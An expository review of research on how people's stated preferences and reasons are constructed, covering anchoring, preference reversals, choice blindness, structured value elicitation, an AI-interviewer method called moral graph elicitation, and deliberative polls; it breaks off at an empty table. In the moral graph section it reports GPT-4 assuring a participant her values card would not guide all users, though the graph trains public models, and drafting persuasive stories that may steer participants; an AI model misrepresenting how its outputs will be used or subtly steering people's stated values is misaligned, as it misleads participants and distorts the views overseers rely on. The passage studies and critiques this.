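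Replications of the anchoring experiments have had mixed results. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) gave 316 students in Amsterdam a bottle of wine. Each student rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, decided whether to sell at that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The fifth of students with the highest rolls wanted 1.07 times as much as the fifth with the lowest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2003 experiment, the ratios ranged from 2.16 for a box of chocolates to 3.46 for the keyboard. The Dutch sample was almost six times as large, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so the 2003 ratios probably greatly overstate how much obviously random numbers affect the value people put on familiar products.

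Anchoring in general, however, is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect, which shrank or disappeared when the anchor was random or people had money at stake. But *Anchoring in Payment*, which covers 16 field studies with 21,997 people, found that suggested amounts influenced customers' real payments under "pay what you want" pricing, and that low suggestions had more influence than high ones.

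The field studies are probably more relevant to surveys than the dice experiments. When respondents hear that a plan would cost each household $60, the number sounds like information about what the plan costs or what other people consider reasonable, even though the researchers picked it at random. Ariely and colleagues cite two earlier studies of public goods in which people who had first answered yes or no to a higher price later offered more.

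### Constructed preferences or noisy measurements

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff put the problem in the title of a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* One possible answer is that people have stable preferences, which surveys measure with random error. If so, all methods will give the same average once researchers ask often enough. The other possibility, which Paul Slovic developed after his work on bets, is that people have some general values and construct a specific answer when asked. How they construct it depends on the task, so different methods will give different averages however often researchers repeat them. In the extreme case, people have no underlying preference and the answer comes entirely from the task. A constructed preference can still be reliable, because the same question may lead to the same construction every time.

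Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested the two theories with 184 people and two bets. The safe bet offered an 80% chance of £12 and the long shot a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of eight certain amounts, from £4 to £11. If someone usually chose the bet over £7 but £8 over the bet, the researchers could infer that the bet was worth about £7.50 to that person. Participants also valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider to the amount they considered just as good.

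When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the values from choices, only 13 people's values (7%) contradicted their usual choice between the bets. With the slider, 85% of people valued the long shot more highly, although they had picked the safe bet in 80% of the direct choices. The analysis used the median of each person's four slider values, so random error should mostly have cancelled out. The slider answers were not careless either, because people who valued one long shot far above its safe bet did the same with another pair (a correlation of 0.89). But the size of that gap had no correlation with the corresponding gap inferred from their choices.

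Random error therefore can't explain most reversals, but the extreme version of the constructed view doesn't fit well either. Participants' choices were largely consistent, which would be surprising if they had made up a new preference each time. They seem to have had one fairly stable way of choosing and another of pricing. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) reach a similar compromise in *Preference Reversals*. They found that people took longer over choices that led to reversals, and explain the pattern by uncertainty about what the bets are worth and a tendency to overprice long shots.

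A government comparing two environmental projects may find that people put a higher price on the one they would vote against. Loomes and Pogrebna suggest that yes-or-no questions at a single price, as the NOAA panel recommended for oil spills, may be good enough for cost–benefit analysis if the sample is large. Collins and James (2015) also found fewer such reversals when the pricing task was more like a choice. A vote is closer to the decision the method is meant to inform, but the price in the question can still anchor people's answers.

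Even inconsistency within a single task may be more than error. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) found that people choosing repeatedly between the same lotteries switched more when the options' most noticeable features favored different choices. Neither the difficulty of the choice nor mental load explained the switching. A parent torn between privacy and early diagnosis might likewise say yes on Monday and no on Friday. The average of her answers would show that she is torn, but not which side she would take after thinking it through.

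Fischhoff argued that people are most likely to have a ready answer when a subject is familiar, matters to them personally, and has few consequences, which they have already experienced. They are least likely to have one when an unfamiliar question makes them weigh very different things against each other. By this standard, people should have fairly stable preferences about supermarket wine, their daily commute or how many alerts they want from their phones. They probably have to construct more of their answer when asked to value a coast they will never visit, ten years with an illness they have never had, or a genetic change their children would inherit. Newborn sequencing lies somewhere between, because most parents already have firm views about their child's health but few have thought about who should keep the child's genome.

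Familiarity with a product is not a complete guide to whether people already have a settled preference about it, since the business students in 2003 must have known what wine was. Market experience doesn't always reveal an existing preference either. When the Dutch students traded wine with each other, the prices they later named became more alike within each trading group, and more so in larger groups. They may have been learning what the wine was worth to them, or copying their trading partners.

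### Defending a choice one did not make

People's explanations of their preferences may be no more reliable than the prices they state. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only the woman they had not chosen had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

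Liking one stranger's face slightly more than another's hardly matters to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) repeated the trick with moral opinions. They gave 160 people in Sweden a survey of 12 statements. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, a lightly glued strip of paper came off, exposing new versions of two statements. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the participant's mark on the scale had not moved. The experimenter then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers.

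Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued clearly at least once for the opposite of their original answer. A researcher who heard only the explanations would have taken many of them for considered views.

People may still have moral opinions despite these results. Participants were looking at their own marks on their own forms, which are normally excellent evidence of what someone has said. Some may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time, and others may have found it awkward to contradict the experimenter. Participants also noticed and corrected many reversals, especially on specific issues where they had taken a strong position. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that giving good reasons for an answer shows that those reasons produced it.

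### When giving reasons changes the answer

Asking people for the reasons behind a preference can also change it. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Some students only rated the jams, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Others first listed why they liked or disliked each jam, and the average correlation for their ratings was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler think that these students focused on qualities that were easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam was, and changed their ratings to match.

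Wilson and colleagues (1993) judged students' choices by their own later satisfaction, since students may have no reason to share the experts' taste. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting by an artist such as Monet or a humorous picture. About a third of those who had first written down reasons took a humorous one, compared with about one in twenty of the others. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their choice. Giving reasons may have favored the humorous pictures because it is probably easier to explain why a captioned photograph of a cat is funny than why a Monet is beautiful.

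Both studies were small and concerned minor matters of taste. Wilson and colleagues had also found that explaining an attitude changes it less if people know a lot about the subject. The experiments are therefore a poor argument against asking parents to think about newborn sequencing, which requires facts they can't get by looking at a poster. But they do suggest that the exercise that made American women keener on sequencing could have misled them by drawing their attention to whatever was easiest to put into words. Researchers could check by asking the women months later whether they were still happy with their decision.

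### Judgments without reasons

People sometimes keep a judgment after running out of reasons for it. In a study that Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy circulated in 2000, students read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, and keep it secret. Most students called this wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but were still sure it was. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that intuition usually produces moral judgments and that reasons come afterwards.

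Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) objected that many people don't believe the story. A student who thinks the siblings will probably suffer later has a reason to condemn the act, even if the interviewer won't accept it. When the researchers set aside people who doubted that the act was harmless or who had another principle against it, hardly anyone was left dumbfounded. The philosopher Peter Railton compared the case to siblings who play Russian roulette and both survive. One can condemn the risk they took even though nobody was hurt.

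Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied with their own experiments. Some participants did admit to having no reason, and those who cited possible harm often failed to apply the same principle to other risky activities, such as contact sports. Some people may therefore have adopted harm as a justification after making their judgment. But inconsistency is weak evidence of this, because most people apply even sincere principles unevenly.

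Dumbfounding probably happens, but less often than the first interviews suggested. It is also a mistake to dismiss someone's objection to gene editing, for example, because she can't defend it in an interview. Her failure to explain it doesn't show whether she is responding to a real risk, a value she has never had to describe, or only the technology's strangeness.

### Four explanations for the gap

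A mother might refuse newborn sequencing soon after giving birth, say she was worried about privacy, and still refuse when the hospital offers to delete the data. There are at least four explanations for why her choice doesn't match her stated reason, and each calls for a different response.

Someone deciding whether to accept a hospital's offer may not realise how much exhaustion affects her choice. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Asking more sincerely or more privately would not have helped, since the shoppers weren't hiding anything. Instead of asking people about their motives, the hospital could make the offer at randomly chosen times and see whether uptake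 changes.

Self-presentation is different because she knows the real reason and prefers not to give it. She may think that "I was tired" sounds like a bad excuse for refusing a test that could help her baby. Privacy does help here. Neal Roese and David Jamieson (1993) reviewed two decades of experiments in which researchers connected people to a machine and claimed that it could detect lies. They found that people then admitted to more attitudes and behaviour that reflected badly on them. Self-presentation is also one possible reason Moral Machine users favoured executives in their choices but equality on the sliders.

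She may also have invented the reason without meaning to deceive anyone, as people did when they defended the wrong photograph. That would explain why she gives a confident answer instead of saying "I don't know", whereas poor access explains only why she doesn't know the true cause. If the hospital tightens its data rules in response to an invented reason, uptake will stay the same. The hospital can test a stated reason by changing the relevant feature of the offer for some parents, as it did when it offered to delete her data. However, her single refusal could also mean that she didn't trust the promise.

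Finally, she may really have changed her mind. She refused because she was tired, thought about privacy when someone asked her to explain, and now cares about it. Her account of the past is wrong, but it is a good guide to what she will do next. Repeating the offer some months later, with and without data storage, would help show whether the new view has lasted. Choosing something does not automatically make people like it more. *Does choice change preferences?* tested this with real-money lotteries and found no such effect. Explaining a view may have more influence. When Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, their opinions moved towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The change was larger among people who had explained the false answers as their own, so a reason someone invents in an interview can become a view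 she holds.

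## Interviews and structured methods that help people articulate their values

If people form some of their preferences while answering questions, researchers can't avoid influencing them, but they can choose how. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) argue that survey designers should act as architects who help people build a value, not as archaeologists looking for one that already exists. They cite an experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1 million, and another with a loss of $10,000. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol 0.91 times as serious as losing $1 million, and the second rated it 0.89 times as serious as losing $10,000. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.94, but the dollar values they implied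 differed by a factor of 100. Like the students who priced wine and keyboards, these people seem to have been able to rank the items without having a dollar value in mind for each. Gregory and colleagues would therefore break the valuation into smaller judgments that people can make more easily.

### Listing what matters

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends identifying values before looking for options, an approach he calls value-focused thinking. His example in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, is air pollution standards, which officials usually compare in parts per million. The people affected care about their health, the view and their jobs, and listing those concerns may suggest options that would not come from listing pollutants.

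The next step is to separate ends from means by asking why each item matters. *Asset Management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, uses the example of a pipeline, where preventing accidents is a means of saving lives and protecting the environment. An analyst who scores accidents as well as deaths and environmental damage counts the same benefit twice.

People leave out many of their own objectives when they list them alone. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked American business students to list what had mattered in choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28 possible objectives. The 62 students who completed the task ticked 13.6 objectives on average, 7.6 of which were missing from their own lists. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they then ranked highest.

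The master list may have led people to tick objectives they didn't really hold, since it is easy to tick anything that sounds sensible. A later experiment with 28 students choosing summer internships partly tested this. The students had a week to write their own lists, and again missed about half of the objectives they later ticked. Some days afterwards, they rated each objective from 1 to 9. Objectives from their own lists averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised on the master list averaged 6.8. A new objective added to the ratings, mentoring other employees, averaged only 2.9.

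The students rejected the false objective, so they did not endorse everything they saw. But it was easy to reject because few interns expect to mentor the staff. Only five students had ticked "helps me improve my communication skills", yet it averaged 4.7 when all of them had to rate it. The experiment ended with the ratings. A harder test would plant a plausible objective in the master list and check whether it affected which internship the students took.

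### Choosing between screening programmes

Gregory and colleagues propose that an analyst turn a list into a decision by meeting with three to ten small groups with different interests, fewer than 100 people in all. Experts supply the facts, and the groups decide what matters and how much.

In an invented example, parents are comparing the heel-prick test with a programme that sequences every newborn's genome and stores the data. They list five objectives: healthier children, low cost, few false alarms, the child's later control over its own genome, and detecting more conditions. When the analyst asks why detection matters, they say that it leads to earlier treatment, so the analyst removes it from the list because it is a means to better health. Discussing the child's control gives them the idea for a third option, sequencing the baby's genome and then deleting the data.

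They score each option from 0 for the worst result available to 100 for the best. Storing the data scores slightly higher on health than deleting it, because doctors could search it again when new treatments appear.

| Objective | Weight | Heel-prick test only | Sequence and delete | Sequence and store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier children | 40% | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Child's control over its genome | 30% | 100 | 80 | 0 |
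| Low cost | 20% | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Few false alarms | 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **60** | **62** | **40** |

A weight measures how much the whole range from 0 to 100 matters. If the most expensive programme cost only £5 more per baby than the cheapest, cost should have a tiny weight, however much the parents care about public money.

The analyst also checks the weights against each other. Suppose the parents first say that the range on health matters twice as much as the range on cost, and that the range on cost matters four times as much as the range on false alarms. Health should then matter eight times as much as false alarms. If they think it matters only four times as much, they have to change one of their answers. Here they decide that cost matters only twice as much as false alarms.

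The total is the sum of each weight times its score, so for sequencing and deleting it is

0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 62

Adding works only if the value of a result on one objective doesn't depend on the results on the others. If parents would stop caring about deletion once a programme saved enough children, the analyst would need a different formula.

Finally, the analyst varies the weights. Moving five percentage points from health to cost puts the heel-prick test ahead, by 65 to 58, so the parents should spend more time on that trade-off. Storing the data can score higher than deleting it only if health has more than eight times the weight of the child's control.

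The result also depends on the analyst's decisions. If "detecting more conditions" had stayed on the list with the same weight as health, and both sequencing programmes had scored 100 on it, the totals would have been 43, 73 and 57. Removing it was right if parents want detection only so that conditions can be treated. But most of the American parents in the waiting-room survey also wanted screening for untreatable conditions, so some people may value knowing for its own sake, and an analyst who talks them out of that changes the result.

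Gregory and colleagues admit that their method, like every other, would affect the values people express. They defend it on the grounds that it leaves a record of each step for critics to examine. Critics could use the record to find where an analyst might have suggested an answer, but not to tell whether the parents would have given it anyway. Gregory and colleagues also propose that analysts return to groups whose totals differ and ask whether small changes in their weights would be acceptable. Any agreement that follows would be weak evidence that the groups already shared the same values. The paper reports no trial of the method, so it has no data on whether repeating the process would give similar results. Researchers could test this by having two analysts separately take similar groups through the same decision and comparing the weights.

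### Asking while the product is still on the drawing board

In value-sensitive design, designers consider values while a technology is still in development. They identify the people who will use it and others it will affect, ask how it could help or harm them, and work out which values are involved. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* describes this approach as the most prominent alternative to applying a ready-made list of principles, such as transparency and fairness, to every product.

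Critics, including Manders-Huits in 2011 and Reijers and Gordijn in 2019, object that the method gives designers no way to tell morally relevant values from arbitrary wishes. Parents might want a talking teddy bear to be blue and to record their child's conversations. The designer needs a reason to treat the child's privacy as more than another preference, and interviews alone don't provide one.

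One reply is that ethical theories can. In the same paper, 71 students of information systems analysed a talking teddy bear, an app for bicycle couriers or an online medical service. They answered three questions about the product:

- What consequences could its widespread use have? (utilitarianism)
- Which virtues or vices could it encourage? (virtue ethics)
- Which of their personal maxims, among those they would want as universal laws, would it support or harm? (deontology, the ethics of duty)

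The three questions produced 1,264 ideas about values and virtues, which were far more varied than the usual lists of principles. The question about consequences prompted the most ideas (583), while the question about maxims brought up values such as equality and freedom that were often missing from answers to the other two.

The results also show how strongly a question can steer people's answers. Two-thirds of the ideas from the virtue question were about virtues. The students weren't asked about nature, and they came up with only one environmental value, a greener city with fewer delivery cars. Privacy and health came up often, perhaps because the students had heard so much about them. Since every student used all three theories, the study can't show how many of these ideas they would have had without them.

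The students were also guessing what would matter to couriers, children and patients. Asking those people would be a better test, especially if they answered before seeing the students' ideas. The theories give the designer a reason to call something a moral value, but this only partly answers the critics, because the designer still has to choose a theory. A utilitarian might let the bear record children if this prevented enough harm, while someone who thinks in terms of duties might refuse.

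### From an interview to a moral graph

A more recent method, moral graph elicitation, uses an AI interviewer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* to describe people's values in enough detail to train an AI model. They tried it on 500 Americans recruited online to match the population in age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes.

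Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and then GPT-4, an OpenAI model, interviewed them about their answers.

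The interview is meant to identify a participant's values, defined as criteria they use in making choices that are not merely means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects a value. If a participant offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, when the participant had lived by it, or what a person they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for when choosing. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% ended up with a card.

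Next, participants judged which values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one card to another, such as a parent who starts by instilling discipline and comes to think curiosity is a better route to the same personal growth. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one. If a majority agreed, the team drew an arrow from the old card to the new one, for that context only. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

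To find the winning cards, the team used PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. In its standard form,

score of a card = (1 − d) / N + d × (the sum of the shares it receives)

where N is the number of cards and d is usually 0.85. The method divides each card's score equally among the cards its arrows point to. Suppose there are three cards, and people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. Before rescaling, B scores 0.05, A scores 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.093, and D scores 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.093 = 0.129. A and D each won one comparison, but D ranks higher because it won against a card that had itself won. It also ranks above B, although nobody compared the two. This is reasonable only if judgments of wisdom are transitive, which Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge needs more research.

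In the abortion case, a card called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank as votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count. It was the most common card among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. The team sees this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. But the evidence is one card from about 13 conversations. Someone who thinks abortion is killing also may not accept that considering one makes a person an expert on its morality.

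About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 75% said they had gained respect for the others. The team also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. Moral graph elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every question about legitimacy. Another 89% figure is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. The main text gives it as the share of participants who thought their card had ended up in a fair position in the graph, while an appendix gives it as the share who endorsed a winning card ahead of their own, which would be a much stronger result.

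### What the interviewer may have added

The paper includes one complete interview, with a woman who first said that the girl should not have the abortion because it would be murder. GPT-4 asked about her own life, and she described a time she had thought she was pregnant. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned.

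She approved the card only for Christians because she considered other religions false. GPT-4 assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although the purpose of the graph is to train models for the public. She repeated her condition, and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value. The card omits both her condition and her belief that abortion is murder. She may well value faith in the way the card describes, but a model that followed it would help a Muslim be a better Muslim, which she had said would violate her own faith.

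When the software judged that a new card meant the same as an existing one, it showed the participant the existing card instead, so some of the card may have come from another participant. In a later check, 95% said that the shared card represented them well. That could mean the matches were good, or that people accept any card that sounds sympathetic, much as the Swedish participants defended survey answers they had never given. Showing some people a card from a very different conversation would help to separate the two explanations. If, say, 80% accepted that card too, the 95% would be weak evidence that the matches were good.

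Participants were also as willing to apply cards from the other two scenarios to their own scenario (38.3%) as they were to apply cards from the same scenario (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own, and vague cards would also fit any scenario.

The judgments of wisdom are even more open to suggestion, because GPT-4 had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A reader might agree that a parent grew wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, but agree just as readily with a well-written story about the opposite change. The team could test this by showing each version to a random half of the participants, as careful pollsters do with two versions of a statement. If 70% approved of one direction and 65% of the other, most of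 the agreement would come from the storytelling.

The paper acknowledges this risk but reports no such comparison, no second round of interviews with the same people, and no check on their later behaviour. A second round should use a different interviewer, because GPT-4 could make the same suggestion both times and so produce a consistent answer that was never the participant's own.

### Thick models of value

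In December 2025 the method's three inventors joined a larger group to defend the general idea behind it in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI systems and institutions need "thick" models of value, which have more structure than a ranking of preferences or a written principle. Zhi-Xuan had already criticised rankings as "thin". A principle such as "be helpful" leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI could use that principle to justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

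A thick model restricts what can count as a value without specifying which values are right. Edelman and colleagues describe four kinds of restriction. A model can accept only criteria that people see as part of living well, or only those with a basis in real situations and practices. It can also check that a value holds up from different points of view, or that it improves on an earlier value, for instance by correcting an omission. An AI assistant using this kind of model might learn that a user who asks about healthy living wants energy and enjoyment more than better test results.

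These restrictions could help keep out fads and addictions, which look the same as values in a record of clicks. But they can also keep out sincere moral claims. The woman in the interview believed that abortion was wrong for everyone, and the method treats such statements as slogans with a more personal value behind them. Klingefjord and colleagues report that they had to leave conflicts unresolved only about 4% of the time. That rate is probably low partly because the method's definition of value excludes what people disagree about most.

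Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what users want from suggestions they merely accepted. They raise this as a problem with unstructured text, but it applies equally to an interview with GPT-4, whatever the format of the card. They list how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open research question, and describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

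### When choices and reasons conflict

Another approach is to look for people whose choices don't match their reasons, and ask them about the mismatch. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of 1,376 people about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice. For example, someone might support a policy that usually appeals to people who value sustainability, but mention only its economic benefits. A council that misread this reason could lose the person's support when those benefits disappeared.

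When people's choices conflict with their stated reasons, the researchers' program gives priority to the reasons. This brought its estimates of people's values closer to those of human evaluators, but it assumes that the stated reasons reveal why people chose as they did. The experiments with swapped photographs and with stockings cast doubt on that assumption. People's later choices would have been a better standard for judging the estimates than the evaluators' opinions.

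The program also selects the people whose choices differ most from their reasons, so that someone can follow up with them first. This worked about as well as standard ways of selecting whom to ask. However, the test used existing labels for what participants had written, so nobody followed up with them. Some might have corrected the program's reading or changed their choice or reasons.

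## Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and public consultations

An interview can help one person work out what she values, but officials also have to decide for people who disagree with her. In a deliberative forum, citizens, usually chosen by lot, learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. The 133 people who considered newborn sequencing before the Generation Study took part in one.

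Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are the best-known kinds of public deliberation. Governments also hold open consultations, where anyone can respond without learning about or discussing the issue first. British officials have twice used several of these methods to gather views on the same technology, and the results depended heavily on who took part.

### How a deliberative poll works

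Most people have little reason to study a policy, because one person's opinion hardly affects it. Social scientists call this rational ignorance, and it means ordinary polls often record first impressions. The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if people had a good reason to pay attention.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes a method in which researchers survey a random sample of the public and then invite its members to spend a weekend discussing the issue. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. They talk in small groups with a trained moderator, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree. Participants don't have to reach a consensus, and at the end they all answer the original survey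 again.

A control group of similar people answers both surveys but skips the weekend. Then

effect of the event = change among participants − change in the control group

Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change can greatly alter a deliberative poll's result. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reported on a deliberative poll about AI chatbots in four countries. In Germany, participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Support also fell by 0.5 points in the control group, which held no discussions, leaving a difference of 0.2 points that could easily be due to chance.

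A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 150 members, who meet over several weekends, write recommendations and vote on them. Members can propose ideas the organisers hadn't thought of, whereas people in a deliberative poll can only rate the proposals in the questionnaire. But assemblies rarely have a control group, so it is harder to tell how much the meetings changed members' views.

### Mitochondrial replacement

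Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal diseases. To prevent these diseases, doctors can move the main part of the parents' DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, before or after fertilisation. The child then has a tiny amount of DNA from a third person, which a daughter would pass on to her children. The HFEA's *Third scientific review* explains that British law did not permit either version as a treatment, because both alter the mitochondrial DNA of an egg or embryo.

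In 2012 the government asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, to consult the public on the ethics. The HFEA commissioned interviews with a representative sample of nearly 1,000 people and held workshops in three cities, where about 30 people per city met twice to learn about and discuss the techniques. Its online questionnaire, which anyone could answer, received more than 1,800 responses. Participedia also lists two open meetings and a focus group of patients.

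In the representative survey, supporters of the techniques outnumbered opponents. Most people in the workshops also supported them, provided that regulation was strict, but a majority in the open questionnaire was against them. BioEdge's *Three-Parent Children in UK Possible After HFEA Report* (Cook, 2013) reports that the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that opposed the techniques, pointed to this majority and suggested that the HFEA had misrepresented public support. The HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, maintained that there was "broad support" and that people with concerns about safety trusted scientists and the regulator to judge when the techniques were ready (Cook, 2013).

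Jardine's conclusion is reasonable if the survey and the workshops are better evidence of public opinion than the questionnaire, and they probably are. Suppose s is the share of the public in favour of a technique, o is the share against, and opponents are r times as likely as supporters to fill in a form. If undecided people don't respond, then

share of responses against = (o × r) / (s + o × r)

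If 60% of people are in favour, 20% are against, and opponents are four times as likely to respond as supporters, 57% of the responses from these two groups will be against. Religious groups and campaigners had strong reasons to respond, while people who mildly approved of helping a few families had very little reason to. This kind of questionnaire is good for collecting objections, including some that a random sample of 1,000 people might never mention, but the number of responses on each side mainly reflects who was motivated to respond.

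The government largely accepted the HFEA's advice. In a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, *Mitochondria Replacement*, 2013), it acknowledged that many respondents had significant ethical reservations, but proposed to allow the techniques for serious mitochondrial disease. Most of the roughly 1,850 responses to its 2014 consultation on draft regulations were again hostile, but by then the government was asking how to regulate the techniques, not whether to permit them. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48.

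In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies. All were healthy at birth, and the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease. The births support the forecast that the technique could work, but they are irrelevant to some people's objection that it is wrong to make genetic changes that children can inherit, however safe the changes are.

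### The "GM Nation?" debate

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. According to the Open University, six regional events led to between 400 and 700 local meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers knew that the meetings would attract people with strong views, so for comparison they also recruited ten groups from the general public, 77 people in all, who met twice, two weeks apart.

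The forms were overwhelmingly hostile. *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, published by GMWatch, a website that campaigns against the technology, reports that 54% of respondents never wanted to see the crops grown in the UK, and that 86% were not happy to eat the food, while 8% were. The recruited groups started out less decided and saw more possible benefits, but they grew more worried about the risks as they learned more. So self-selection made the public look more hostile than it was, but some of the hostility might have developed anyway if more people had studied the subject. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the change in the recruited groups came from the meetings and how much from the news that summer.

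Independent evaluators then commissioned their own survey from the polling firm MORI. It found 36% against genetically modified food, 13% in favour and 39% undecided. In GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, one of the evaluators, Nick Pidgeon, concludes that outright opposition was probably lower than many of the debate's findings indicated, although concern about the risks was widespread. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) notes that 85% thought too little was known about long-term health effects to make a decision.

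The survey and the forms asked different questions, but the formula from the mitochondrial example gives a rough idea of the bias. A public divided 36 to 13 would have produced the forms' results if opponents were only about four times as likely as supporters to fill one in. The more serious distortion was that the undecided, the largest group in the survey, were almost absent from the forms.

The debate was also underfunded. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until June 2003, told the Open University that "the Government didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". In March 2004 ministers approved one type of modified maize with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. The debate may have contributed to those conditions, but so did farm trials, which had found that the way farmers would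 manage other modified crops harmed wildlife.

### Polls run with AI companies

Since 2022, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid for several deliberative forums about its products, most of them with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford. Democracy Technologies says the collaboration was the first time a private company had initiated a deliberative poll about its products. Participants meet by video in small groups, and software moderates by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk and intervening when someone is rude.

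The 2023 poll on chatbots had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. Chang and colleagues compared how participants' and controls' opinions changed on 36 proposals in each country. The difference was statistically significant for 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Since about two of 36 would look significant by chance, the evidence that the weekend changed Americans' opinions is weak.

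The clearest effect was on privacy. In all four countries, participants became less willing than the controls to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, by 1.1 points in Brazil and about 0.5 in the others. They also became more willing to allow this if users knew and could delete their history. Both shifts were significant except in Germany, where they went in the same direction as elsewhere.

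Even with a control group, the comparison is imperfect. The participants came from panels of people who had volunteered to answer surveys, and only 9.4% of those who took the first survey joined the discussions. In Germany, participants' first answers differed significantly from the control group's on 13 of the 36 proposals. Five of the eight significant German changes were on these proposals, and in all five the participants moved towards the control group. Discussion may have broadened their views, but unusually high or low first results also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The report's claim that its results generalise to each country's population is therefore too strong.

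A newer poll, in November 2025, was about glasses with a built-in AI model that can see and record what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the results for 319 Americans.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
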